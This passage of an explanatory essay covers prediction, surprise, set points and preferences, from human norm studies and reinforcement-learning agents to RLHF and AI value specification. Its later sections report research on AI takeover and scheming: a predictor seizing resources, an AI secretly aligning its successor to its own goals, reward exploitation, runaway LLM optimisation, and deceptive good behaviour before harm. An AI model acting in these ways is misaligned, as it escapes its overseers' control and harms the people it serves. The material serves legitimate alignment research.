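More specifically, Worley's proposal implies that people will confuse what is usual with what is good. They do, to some extent. In *Normality*, Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe (2017) asked some people for the average amount of various things, such as hours of television watched in a day, and others for the ideal or normal amount. The "normal" amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal. If people think the average is four hours and the ideal is two, they might call three hours normal. Their idea of normality therefore includes a judgement about what is good. The study shows how people use the word "normal", but it doesn't show that being usual makes anything seem better to them.

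Lindström and colleagues (2018) tested that directly in nine experiments that varied how common generous and selfish behaviour was in a simulated group. Participants judged either kind of behaviour more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when it was common. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho (2017) told children aged 4 to 13 about imaginary groups with harmless customs, such as eating a certain kind of berry. The children disapproved of a member who ate a different kind, and younger children disapproved more than older ones.

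These results count against the idea that people keep "is" and "ought" fully apart, but they do not show that prediction error is why people mix the two. If most people in a group do something, an observer may take this as evidence that it is acceptable or that there is a good reason for it, as Demski argued. Or she may want to fit in, and Lindström and colleagues explained their own results with a model of conformity.

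To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to test an act that is rare but easy to predict. For example, one man in a village might have bowed every day for thirty years while everyone else shook hands, so that nobody is surprised when he bows. If the villagers disapprove of bowing because it causes prediction errors, they should have stopped minding his bowing long ago, but if they disapprove because it is uncommon, they should mind it as much as ever. The studies of commonness did not make this comparison, so they can't show whether people respond to rarity or to prediction error.

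### The cost of being unpredictable

In *The sense of should*, Jordan Theriault, Liane Young and Lisa Feldman Barrett (2021) propose a theory of how prediction could produce a feeling of obligation. They start from the idea that the brain uses energy to process prediction errors. Other people are an important source of such errors, and they are easier to predict when we behave as they expect. If an office worker suddenly stops greeting her colleagues, some will avoid her, others will ask what is wrong, and she will have to work out what each of them is thinking. Her brain learns to anticipate the energy this takes. She feels this anticipation as a pressure to say good morning, which they call the "sense of should".

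The theory explains why people feel obliged to follow customs they consider pointless, such as facing the door in a lift. It also explains why this pressure depends on what others expect and not only on what they do. People need not find surprises unpleasant in themselves, since the pressure comes from the consequences of surprises.

People who condemn common practices are the obvious counterexample. In 1738 Benjamin Lay went to the Quakers' yearly meeting in Burlington, New Jersey, and denounced those who owned slaves. He ran a sword through a hollowed-out book in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice. The Quakers expelled him, as he must have known they might. Slaveholding was common and accepted around him, so a rule that common practices are moral would have led him to approve of it. Speaking out also made his social world much less predictable.

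Theriault, Young and Barrett could answer that their theory concerns social pressure, which is only one influence on what people do, and that Lay may have felt that pressure strongly and acted against it. That is fair, but then the sense of should explains what he resisted, and something else has to explain why he thought slavery was wrong. They could also say that he was trying to stay predictable to himself, or to God, and he may well have been. But a slaveholder who had always defended slavery would have been just as predictable to himself, so consistency does not explain why Lay felt obliged to speak and the slaveholder did not.

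Experiments suggest that Lay differed from other people more in degree than in kind. In *Opposing torture*, Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Linda Skitka (2012) exposed people who opposed torture to a group in which the majority appeared to support it. People with stronger moral convictions resisted the majority more. The study does not show where such convictions come from, and people can move towards a majority without coming to believe it is right. Still, it is evidence that moral convictions can lead people to resist others' expectations, whereas the sense of should would lead them to conform.

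Promises that nobody else knows about offer another test. Suppose a man promises his dying grandmother that he will look after her garden, and nobody else hears him. After her death, no one expects him to do it, and no one will behave less predictably if he lets the weeds grow. If he felt obliged only because surprising people makes them less predictable, the feeling should fade as he learns that breaking this promise would have no such effect. If it lasts for years, a defender of the theory could call it a habit formed with living people, but such a habit should weaken when nothing reinforces it. An experiment could follow people who have made private promises like this and ask them each year whether they still feel bound.

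## Simulated agents that seek or avoid surprise

Researchers can choose a simulated agent's objective, whereas they have to infer what people and animals are trying to achieve. They can build agents that avoid surprise, seek it or look after a simulated body, then compare how they behave. The best-known experiments with agents that avoid or seek surprise date from 2017 to 2019. Newer work includes agents with more elaborate bodies and a comparison of ways to specify an agent's preferences.

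### Rewarding the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded an agent for being in states that its own recent past made probable. During each episode, such as one game of Tetris, the agent fits a statistical model to the states it has seen so far. Each new state then earns

reward = ln (probability of the new state under the model)

The reward is the negative of surprise. Suppose an agent in a garden has recorded still air on 8 of its first 10 steps and wind on the other 2. Another step of still air gives a reward of ln 0.8 = −0.22, while a step of wind gives ln 0.2 = −1.61. If the next 10 steps are all still, the probability of still air rises to 0.9 and the reward for it rises to −0.11. The agent also receives the model as an input, so it can learn that staying somewhere now will make that place more familiar later.

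This agent has no separate preference distribution. It is rewarded for whatever it has encountered most often, so it is a fairly literal test of the idea that the predictable is good.

Berseth and colleagues tested it in worlds that become disordered by themselves. In Tetris, blocks keep falling until they fill the board. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. In other tests, a simulated humanoid robot slides towards a cliff, stands on a treadmill that carries it backwards, or balances on a pedestal while random forces push it and objects fly at it.

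After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played Tetris almost perfectly and no longer lost, although it got no reward for clearing rows. In Doom, it dodged fireballs. When it controlled the robot, it got no reward for staying on its feet, but it learned to brace itself at the edge of the cliff and to jump forward on the treadmill.

The behaviour looks purposeful because surprise is hard to avoid in these worlds. A Tetris board starts empty, so a nearly empty board is familiar to the agent and a tall pile is surprising. Blocks keep arriving whatever the agent does, so it can only keep the board familiar by clearing rows.

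Berseth and colleagues measured how much a world has this effect by comparing how unpredictable the states were that different agents visited. In Tetris, their agent's states scored 11.9 lower than a random agent's, while an agent rewarded for novelty scored about the same as the random one. In the Atari game Berzerk, their agent scored only 2.9 lower than the random agent, but the novelty seeker scored 17.2 higher. Berzerk stays fairly orderly unless the player does something skilful, so an agent can avoid surprise there without learning much. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason, and had deliberately picked unstable worlds for their tests.

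They argue that the real world is more like Tetris because weather, decay and other creatures constantly disturb it. Much of life is like this, but people also build places where very little happens. In the prisoner's cell, an agent of this kind could get a high reward by sitting still.

Another of their tests contains something like a dark room. Enemies chase the agent through a house, and it can escape into a room they cannot enter. The doors on the way are in different places each time, so the agent experiences more surprise while it looks for them. Under the best policy found in training, the agent goes through this surprise and then has a long period of calm. Entering the room is sensible here because the designers put the danger outside it.

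However, the agent explored too little to find the room when it had only the familiarity reward. It reached the room only when the experimenters added a bonus for visiting states it had rarely seen. It also needed a novelty bonus to learn to walk well on the treadmill. The two rewards can work together because the bonus compares a state with everything the agent has met in training, while the familiarity reward compares it only with the current episode. These results support Demski's suspicion that such agents explore little.

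The experimenters could also set the agent's goal by choosing its memories. When they filled its memory with pictures of a Tetris board arranged as a box or a checkerboard, it tried to build those patterns instead of clearing the board. The objective was the same, but the invented memories worked like a preference distribution. In a similar test, eight recordings of successful walking helped the robot learn to walk faster and fall less often. Berseth and colleagues add that the behaviour depends strongly on what the agent can observe, because a change it can't detect does not surprise it. An agent that could not see the height of the pile would have no reason to keep it low.

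They also trained a Tetris player in the ordinary way, with a penalty for losing, and the agent that avoided surprise played just as well. Someone watching both would struggle to tell which had been penalised for losing. The experiment shows that avoiding surprise is enough to produce good play in this simulated world, but not that a person who plays well is trying to avoid surprise. A simulation can refute the claim that a behaviour requires a particular kind of objective. To find out which objective a brain uses, researchers need cases where the candidate objectives lead to different behaviour, as in the salt experiment with rats.

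Others have used the familiarity reward to supplement a main reward. In a simulation of energy use, *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) gave the familiarity reward a weight of about 0.12. Energy use became steadier, but the main reward still specified the system's goal.

### Rewarding surprise

Agents rewarded for prediction error do the opposite. The agent predicts what it will observe after each action, and the further the prediction is from the truth, the larger its reward:

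curiosity reward = size of the difference between the predicted and the actual observation

In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues used this kind of reward to train agents in Doom and Super Mario Bros., and the agents learned to explore without any points from the game. A year later, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 games and other environments, and the agents often scored well. Burda and colleagues also trained an agent on a novelty reward combined with the game's own points. It beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may have to do many things correctly before earning any points.

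Video games suit agents that seek surprise. As Berseth and colleagues point out, new and interesting things happen in these games mainly when the player does something specific and coherent, such as finding a key and opening a door. Curiosity can also teach an agent to stay alive, because dying usually returns it to the start of the game, which it has seen many times. The same agent might learn to die as often as possible if each death led to a different and spectacular scene.

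Berseth and colleagues saw something similar when they put two curious agents into their unstable worlds. In Tetris, the agents stacked blocks in increasingly varied patterns, and their scores fell as they trained. The curious robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, falling in many different ways.

The noisy television is a simpler trap. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor four times, and its prediction errors are 8, 4, 2 and 1. In the next room, a television shows random images, and the agent's error there stays at 6. An agent rewarded for the size of its errors will soon prefer the television and keep preferring it. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent a remote control that changed the channel at random, the agent took much longer to learn its way through.

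Pathak and colleagues had tried to prevent such problems by making their agent attend only to features that help it work out which action it had just taken. The agent then ignores leaves blowing in the wind, because it did not move them. But this doesn't help with the remote control, because pressing the button does change the picture.

Rewarding progress in reducing prediction error avoids the trap more directly. In the corridor, the error falls by 4, then 2, then 1, while in front of the television it does not fall. Gershman credits this idea to earlier work in machine learning, and it matches Demski's view of human curiosity.

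Other designers use errors in predicting reward instead of errors in predicting what the agent will see. Gershman describes a 2020 system with two learners. One controls the agent during training and seeks out large reward prediction errors, good or bad. The other learns from the same experience how to get reward, and takes over when training ends. Surprise is useful during training because the second learner can learn from it, and the designer decides when training ends. A 2025 method, Positive Error Bias, favours actions that the agent expects to turn out better than predicted.

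An agent that seeks surprise looks purposeful when it has to work to make interesting events happen, and one that avoids surprise looks purposeful when it has to work to keep things calm. Many people face both situations in a day. Neither objective alone explains why a nurse may spend her shift trying to prevent surprises on a busy ward and then switch to reading a detective novel on the train home.

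### Bodies that need looking after

A third kind of agent has a simulated body with set points, and its reward is how much closer it gets to them, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. Naoto Yoshida combined this formula with deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks learn from reward. The agents in Yoshida (2018) learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable, in some cases from images. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several rewards based on bodily needs and found that rewarding the change in drive worked best.

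The most detailed of these experiments concerns diet. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) simulates a four-legged animal with eight motorised joints in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls. The animal has separate levels of red and blue nutrient, each with a set point of 0. Both levels fall steadily, and the animal dies if either goes below −1 or above 1. Without food, an animal that starts at its set points dies after about five and a half minutes of simulated time.

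An animal that is short only of blue gains reward by eating a blue ball and loses reward by eating a red one. The animals learned from this reward to walk, find food and pick the colour they lacked. They weren't rewarded for walking or for approaching a ball, but small penalties for leaning over and for using a lot of force gave them some help.

Yoshida and colleagues then tested what the trained simulated animals did when every ball contained the same unbalanced mixture. Biologists have described three patterns in real animals with only unbalanced food. Suppose an animal would ideally eat 10 units of each nutrient, but its only food contains four parts red to one part blue.

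| What the animal does | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Gets as close as it can to the target overall | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Eats until the surplus equals the shortfall | 16 | 4 |
| Eats until it has enough blue and ignores red | 40 | 10 |

The simulated animals showed all three patterns, depending on their metabolism. In the first group, the two nutrients were independent. In the second, the body used a surplus of one to make up for a lack of the other. In the third, the red level never changed. All three groups had the same set points and reward formula.

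The experimenters then returned to the first metabolism but gave blue more weight in the animal's drive. As blue's weight rose from equal to red's to 16 times red's, the animals moved from the first pattern towards the third. An observer who saw an animal ignore red would therefore not know whether it had a different body or different priorities. This makes it harder to infer values from behaviour, even if we know that the animal is regulating set points.

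The simulated animals resemble real ones less closely than the three patterns make it seem. The designers wrote each metabolism with the patterns in mind, the nutrients were imaginary, and the averages included only animals that survived the test. Animals in the first group also ate more of the red nutrient than the theory predicted when the food was mostly red. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that these animals had learned in training to collect blue balls when short of the blue nutrient, and kept doing so although those balls now contained mostly red.

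Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, list other behaviours that follow from set points without a separate reward, including caution. Suppose an animal is 20 units short of energy and can choose a guaranteed meal of 10 or a 50% chance of 20. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, the guaranteed meal lowers it from 400 to 100, a reward of 300. The gamble lowers it to 0 half the time and leaves it at 400 otherwise, an average reward of 200. The animal therefore takes the guaranteed meal. If the designer had defined drive as plain distance, both options would have an average reward of 10 and the animal would be indifferent, so the caution comes from the squaring as well as the set point.

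They also cite a 2023 experiment by Zack Dulberg and colleagues, whose agent resembles Worley's picture of the mind. Dulberg's team divided the agent into several learners, each responsible for one need, and let them compete over what to do next. The divided agent coped better with complex environments than a single learner did. This is evidence that a collection of controllers can be a good design, though each of these controllers tries to meet a need, not to predict accurately.

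In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated foragers tried to keep their needs satisfied without moving more than necessary. Their behaviour varied with the layout of the environment as well as with their needs, and they showed signs of planning when resources were sparse.

Some researchers want to extend set points beyond food and water. Yoshida and colleagues mention work on whether agents that track each other's drives become helpful. A designer can easily arrange this with the formula by making one agent's drive rise when its neighbour is hungry, so that feeding the neighbour is rewarding. But the designer has then decided that the neighbour matters. Lee and colleagues argue that an artificial agent's internal variables can be abstract and need not belong to a biological body, and *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes rewarding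 AI systems for the condition of their own operating signals. In both cases, someone still has to decide which variables count and what condition is good.

### Four ways to write down a goal

Active inference agents need a preference distribution, and Torresan and colleagues tested how much its form matters. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid with no obstacles, and the goal was the bottom right corner. The agents could always see which tile they were on, but they had to learn where each action would take them and had no record of their past actions. With four possible moves at each of four steps, an agent had 256 sequences to consider. Six of these lead to the goal, each with two moves right and two moves down.

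The experimenters varied the agents' preferences in two ways. A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft goal spread it out, with more on tiles fewer steps away. Some agents had the same preference distribution at every step, while others had a different one at each step, which gave them a series of intermediate goals along one route to the corner. Ten agents of each kind played 200 episodes.

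| Preferences | Reaching the final goal | Learning about the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten agents in every episode from the eighth on | Mostly one route |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after the main learning phase | Mostly one route |
| Soft, final goal only | At least 60% of agents in most later episodes | All six routes |
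| Hard, final goal only | Much the same, but slightly less often overall | All six routes |

Intermediate goals helped the agents succeed but reduced what they learned. An agent with a preferred tile for every step has little reason to find out what happens elsewhere. The agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but learned more accurately what each action does across the grid.

Agents with soft final goals spent 15 per cent of their time on the goal tile, slightly more than the 14.2 per cent for agents with hard final goals. Both figures are low partly because the maximum appears to be 20 per cent, as an episode had five steps and the goal was four moves away.

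The agents with only a final goal improved at first, but around the fiftieth episode many suddenly began to fail, before recovering. Torresan and colleagues attribute such failures to the risk term in expected free energy, which compares where the agent expects to be with where it prefers to be. A vague forecast can score better on this comparison than a confident forecast of being somewhere other than the preferred place.

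Suppose an agent's preferences are 0.92 for the goal tile and 0.01 for each of the other eight. If it is certain that it will be on a wrong tile, its risk for that step is ln (1 ÷ 0.01) = 4.61. If it gives every tile the same probability, its risk is only 1.91. A four-step sequence that it knows will reach the goal crosses three wrong tiles first, so the total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. A four-step sequence it has never tried might score 4 × 1.91 = 7.6. On this term alone, the agent would choose the untried sequence over the one it knows will reach the goal.

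Hard intermediate goals remove the problem. Each tile along the chosen route becomes the preferred one for its step, so the familiar sequence scores 4 × 0.08 ≈ 0.3. Soft goals also help a little, because tiles near the goal are no longer as bad as tiles far away.

Two other features of the design limited the damage. The agents' ordinary free energy counted against unfamiliar sequences, and the agents added up the support for each next move across all 256 sequences rather than following the single most probable one. Right and down usually had the most support even when the most probable sequence was one that failed. The mistakes also had some use, since trying an unfamiliar sequence shows the agent where it leads. The risk term therefore added to the exploration produced by the novelty terms, which the formula contains for that purpose.

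The simulated world had only nine tiles and every move had a predictable result, so the percentages would not carry over to larger worlds. The most successful agents also received the most instruction, because the researchers had picked one of the six routes for them. Torresan and colleagues suggest that agents given only a final goal might cope better if an obstacle blocked a route, but they did not test this.

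## Language models as predictors with added preferences

The agents in these simulations had their objectives from the start. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually train a model only to predict text at first, and then train it further to give the kind of replies people want. We can therefore look at a model trained only to predict, and see what changes when developers add preferences.

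### Predicting text

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model receives a huge amount of text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2 after "the cat sat on the", the surprise when "mat" follows is 1.61 nats. If the adjustment raises the probability to 0.3, the surprise falls to 1.20 nats.

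Here the text already exists, so the model, like a weather forecaster, can reduce its error only by changing its predictions. It has no target state of the world. It has to predict a vegan's blog and a butcher's advertisement equally well, and it is not rewarded for favouring either view.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare this training to perceiving the world only through overheard conversations, which switch every few minutes to different speakers, years and places. If someone draws a sword and calls for the death of heretics, the listener can't tell whether it is history, a fantasy tale or a video game. Kulveit and colleagues think this partly explains why language models state falsehoods as facts, since invented worlds would seem as real to such a listener as the actual one.

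When the model writes, it picks a token according to its own probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. Its predictions now change the text, which they did not do in pretraining. If a story could continue equally well with a locked door or an open one, and the model picks "locked", its later predictions have to fit a locked door. The model made one of its predictions true by picking it, although it had no preference for a locked door.

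### When outputs come back as inputs

Kulveit and colleagues describe language models as atypical active inference agents. The models already act, in the sense that people publish their outputs, follow their plans, feed their text into other software and pick up ideas from them. In 2023 they mostly lacked a way to observe the results, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and little of what the previous generation had caused appeared in the training data.

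Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this gap, partly for commercial reasons. Developers could train new models on web pages that older models had written, fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or update it continuously from its own outputs and the replies. Kulveit and colleagues predicted that models would then learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

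The feedback loop alone is not enough to support that prediction. Suppose a model tells tourists that a small bakery is the most popular in town. They all go there, next year's web pages are full of praise for it, and the next model predicts those pages easily. The world has moved towards the prediction, but the prediction wasn't a set point, because if the tourists had hated the bread and said so, the next model would have learned that instead.

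The training program also did not reward the first model for making the bakery popular, so Demski's objection to predictive hierarchies applies here. A model would learn to make its later inputs easier to predict only if training gave its earlier outputs credit for later accuracy. Continuous updating would shorten the loop but would not necessarily assign credit this way.

If the training did assign credit in this way, the result could be dangerous. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) describes a powerful predictor that could in theory learn to take over resources so that it received only easily predicted inputs. This is a version of the dark room problem in which the agent creates the predictable environment itself.

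Kiefer nevertheless doubts that present-day AI systems will develop into successful schemers. He argues that motivation in living things depends on random physical fluctuations that drive their behaviour, whereas a digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations as noise. On his view, simulated agents have no motivation of their own, so he expects them to exploit flaws in their reward functions. This may be a good argument about whether a machine can care about anything, but it is less reassuring about what a machine can do, since a chess program can beat someone without caring whether it wins.

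### From rewards to a preference distribution

In the second stage, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and the developers train a separate reward model to predict which reply a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly on the reward model.

If only the score mattered, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Everyone who asked for a poem about spring would get the same poem. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the model as it was before this stage:

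objective = average reward − β × divergence from the base model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measured risk in active inference. A larger β means a larger penalty, so β now divides the reward, whereas in the earlier formula for preferences it multiplied it. If p is the trained model's probability for a reply and b is the base model's, the objective is

sum over replies of p × (reward − β × ln (p ÷ b))

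We can move the reward inside the logarithm, because it equals β × ln (exp (reward ÷ β)):

−β × sum over replies of p × ln (p ÷ (b × exp (reward ÷ β)))

The term b × exp (reward ÷ β) is not yet a probability, but it becomes one if we divide it by its total over all replies, Z. This gives a target distribution:

target = b × exp (reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

The objective is then β × ln Z minus β times the divergence of the trained model from this target. The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the trained model matches the target exactly.

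Suppose a user asks whether his business plan is any good. The base model gives a frank reply with probability 0.1 and a flattering one with probability 0.9. The frank reply has a reward of 1, the flattering one has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The frank reply's weight is 0.1 × exp(1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.74, and the flattering reply's is still 0.9. The probability of the frank reply rises to 0.74 ÷ 1.64, or about 0.45.

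| Probability of the frank reply | Average reward | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (base model) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 (ideal policy) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 (always frank) | 1.00 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

Always being frank would earn the most reward, but the penalty would outweigh it. The ideal policy would be frank more than 99.9 per cent of the time with β at 0.1, but only 12 per cent of the time with β at 5.

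The rewards alone correspond to a preference distribution of 0.88 for the frank reply and 0.12 for the flattering one. Multiplying these preferences by the base model's probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to one gives 0.45 again. The ideal policy is therefore a forecast multiplied by a preference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for agents that go through sequences of states.

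This is close to how active inference treats action. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a description by Millidge and others in which the agent assumes it achieved its goals and asks what it most probably did. Similarly, the formula describes the replies the base model would most probably have written, given that they were good.

Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the reward as evidence that updates the base model. But "evidence" is a technical term here, much as "belief" is in active inference. The judgement that frankness deserves a 1 and flattery a 0 came from the people who compared the replies, not from the base model's training text.

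Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They note that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, while some methods that only reduce the divergence from a target distribution work well and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to think of the goal as a distribution rather than a single best reply. But the reward, or some other statement of what people want, still determines that distribution.

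Developers who have copies of a model from before and after preference training have an advantage over anyone trying to infer a person's preferences, since nobody has a copy of a person from before she had preferences. If training reached the ideal, they can calculate the difference in reward between two replies from how much each reply's probability changed. In the example, the frank reply became 4.5 times as probable and the flattering one 0.61 times as probable. The natural logarithm of 4.5 ÷ 0.61 is about 2, and multiplying by β, which is 0.5 here, gives the original difference in reward, 1.

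### Where practice departs from the formula

The reward model only approximates what people want, and people disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which the people who compared replies agreed with each other 68 and 72 per cent of the time. They also came from only a few countries. Even if the reward model fit their judgements perfectly, it would not settle whose preferences the language model should have.

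The exponential magnifies the effect of large mistakes in the reward. Suppose another possible reply to the business plan consists of impressive but meaningless phrases, and the base model gives it with probability one in a million. If the reward model mistakenly gives this reply a 10, its weight is 0.000001 × exp(20) = 485, compared with 1.64 for the other two replies together. The ideal policy would then give the meaningless reply more than 99 per cent of the time. The penalty keeps the model close to its base only when the rewards are moderate.

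Training also only approximates the target. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit penalty often differs little in practice from stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. It also describes a result in which training with the penalty led to higher scores from the reward model at the same distance, but no more of the reward that the developers really wanted.

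If the rewards are moderate, a reply that the base model rarely gives will stay rare. With β at 0.5, a reward of 1 raises a probability of one in a million to at most about seven in a million. The base model's predictions, including those about how an AI would behave, can therefore still affect what the trained model does.

### When predictions about AI become conduct

The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. If a model learns from them that AIs behave this way, and a developer then tells it that it is an AI, it may do the same. In 2025 the alignment researcher Alex Turner called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

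A person can believe that most people in her job take bribes and still refuse one, because she has preferences as well as predictions. A base model playing an AI assistant has only its prediction of what such an assistant would do, so if it predicts bad behaviour, it can behave badly as a direct result.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. One model learned from ordinary text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

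They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. The artificial documents described AI systems in situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503.

| Material about AI | Bad option, questions with matching documents | Bad option, other questions |
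|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect. There were around 2,800 of them for each matching question, so the fall to 9 per cent could be partly because the model had been taught the answers. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on the other questions is better evidence that the effect generalises, although the same AI system wrote both sets of questions.

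The evidence about bad documents is weaker. Their effect did not extend to the other questions. The test also had only two options, presented in both orders, so a model that answered at random would score about 50 per cent, and a score of 51 per cent is hard to interpret as a tendency to misbehave. The result for the filtered model supports the hypothesis better, since that model chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text.

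Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and giving preferred replies. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good documents chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one. But the model trained on bad documents also did better than the ordinary one, which a simple self-fulfilling account wouldn't predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. When they added bad documents late in pretraining instead, some of the harm lasted.

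Adding good documents late also worked. After the further training, a model that had received them throughout chose the bad option 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for one that had received them only in a short extra stage at the end. Adding the documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and that choosing between two options is much simpler than acting over a long period. They could not afford to repeat the training from different random starting points. Their further training left out several methods that leading developers use. The good documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally.

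It is also unclear how much of the effect came from prediction. The documents explained why the AI had rejected the other option, so the models could have learned reasons for behaving well as well as a prediction that AI systems do so. An experiment could separate the two by training one model on reports that AI systems behave well, with no reasons given, and another on the reasons for behaving well, with no mention of AI.

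### Keeping a quantity at its target

People can also give a language model a goal in words, without further training. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, treat a level as a set point when told to keep something at that level. Each model ran each task ten times, for 100 steps each time, and received the full history of its actions and rewards after every step.

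In the simplest task, each model chose how much to eat while random changes moved a bodily quantity up or down. It received a small reward for eating and a large penalty if the quantity strayed more than 10 units from its target. Both models mostly succeeded. In the next task, which had two independent quantities of this kind, both models sometimes drove one far beyond its target.

In one run, GPT-4o mini had both quantities within 5 units of their targets at step 41. It then kept adding to the second, which was 27 units too high by step 50 and 227 by step 100. It earned 3 points for the last 3 units it ate, while the penalty for the excess was about 2,270. In another run, its helpings of the second food rose from 15 to 20, 25, 30 and 35, and eventually reached 325, with the quantity nearly 11,000 above its target. The simple rule of eating only enough to make up any shortfall would have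 worked much better.

In a third task, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two stores. The more a store contained, the less each new unit was worth, and an imbalance brought a penalty. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first store from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units there and 154 in the second. Its last 10 units earned 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 in the second store, before counting the penalty. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped but did not always prevent this.

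The fourth task was to harvest a crop that regrew. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, while GPT-4o mini often took too little. At the end of one run, GPT-4o mini was still repeating the sequence 2, 3, 4, though it could have taken 5 each time without reducing the crop.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, write that the models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong. They prefer to look at individual runs because averaging would hide the pattern. If one run ends 200 units too high on the first quantity and another ends 200 too high on the second, the average is 100 too high on each, which looks balanced. They are right about averages, but they could still have counted the runs that failed. They published examples and the raw logs without overall failure rates, so their report shows that these failures happen but not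 how often.

The results may not hold for newer models, since the two tested date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The models were also told to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged them to maximise something.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. The models may fall back on maximising because their training rewarded it, or because that training added up different goals in a way that made neglecting one acceptable. They may instead be continuing the pattern of their earlier actions. After 15, 20, 25 and 30, the obvious next number is 35, whatever is happening to the quantity. Prediction would then be overriding a set point. This explanation also fits the repeated 2, 3, 4, which did not maximise anything, but it doesn't explain how the pattern started or why the models coped so much better with one quantity than with two.

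The tasks can be done without the history, so an experimenter could show the models only the present state. If the models overshoot because they are copying their own past behaviour, they should then stop, so continued overshooting would make a tendency to maximise more likely. Either result would matter for anyone hoping to make AI safer by giving it bounded goals, because a model can fail to keep to a target stated in its instructions.

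## Proposals for specifying an AI's values

An AI that reliably kept to its targets would still be only as good as those targets. Some researchers hope to find better targets by studying prediction and regulation in living things. One proposal is to measure people's targets in their brains and give those targets to a machine. Another is to build an AI that minimises prediction error and expect it to learn human morals in the process. Others would give an AI several limited set points instead of one quantity to maximise, or copy whatever makes animals want things.

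### Reading values from the brain

Armstrong's point that nobody can infer values from behaviour without normative assumptions holds even in simple cases. Suppose a woman loses to her niece at chess every Sunday. She may want to win but play badly, or want to lose and hide it well. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour doesn't help, because absurd explanations can be as simple as the sensible one.

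Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, describe a woman who notices her heart beating fast. She may take it for attraction and enjoy it, or put it down to exercise and dislike it. They add that people report their own preferences poorly. In their view, training a model on human ratings doesn't solve the problem, because it only hands the evaluation over to the raters.

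Brain measurements might settle some of these cases. If every lost game produced a strong error signal in the aunt's brain, it would be reasonable to think she had wanted to win. In the best case, researchers would find the set point behind each signal and check the full list of set points before anyone built an AI to follow it. Worley thought this advance check was the main attraction. He considered it dangerous to judge a method only by watching the AI it produces, because the AI might behave well for years and then do something terrible that a good theory of its goals would have predicted.

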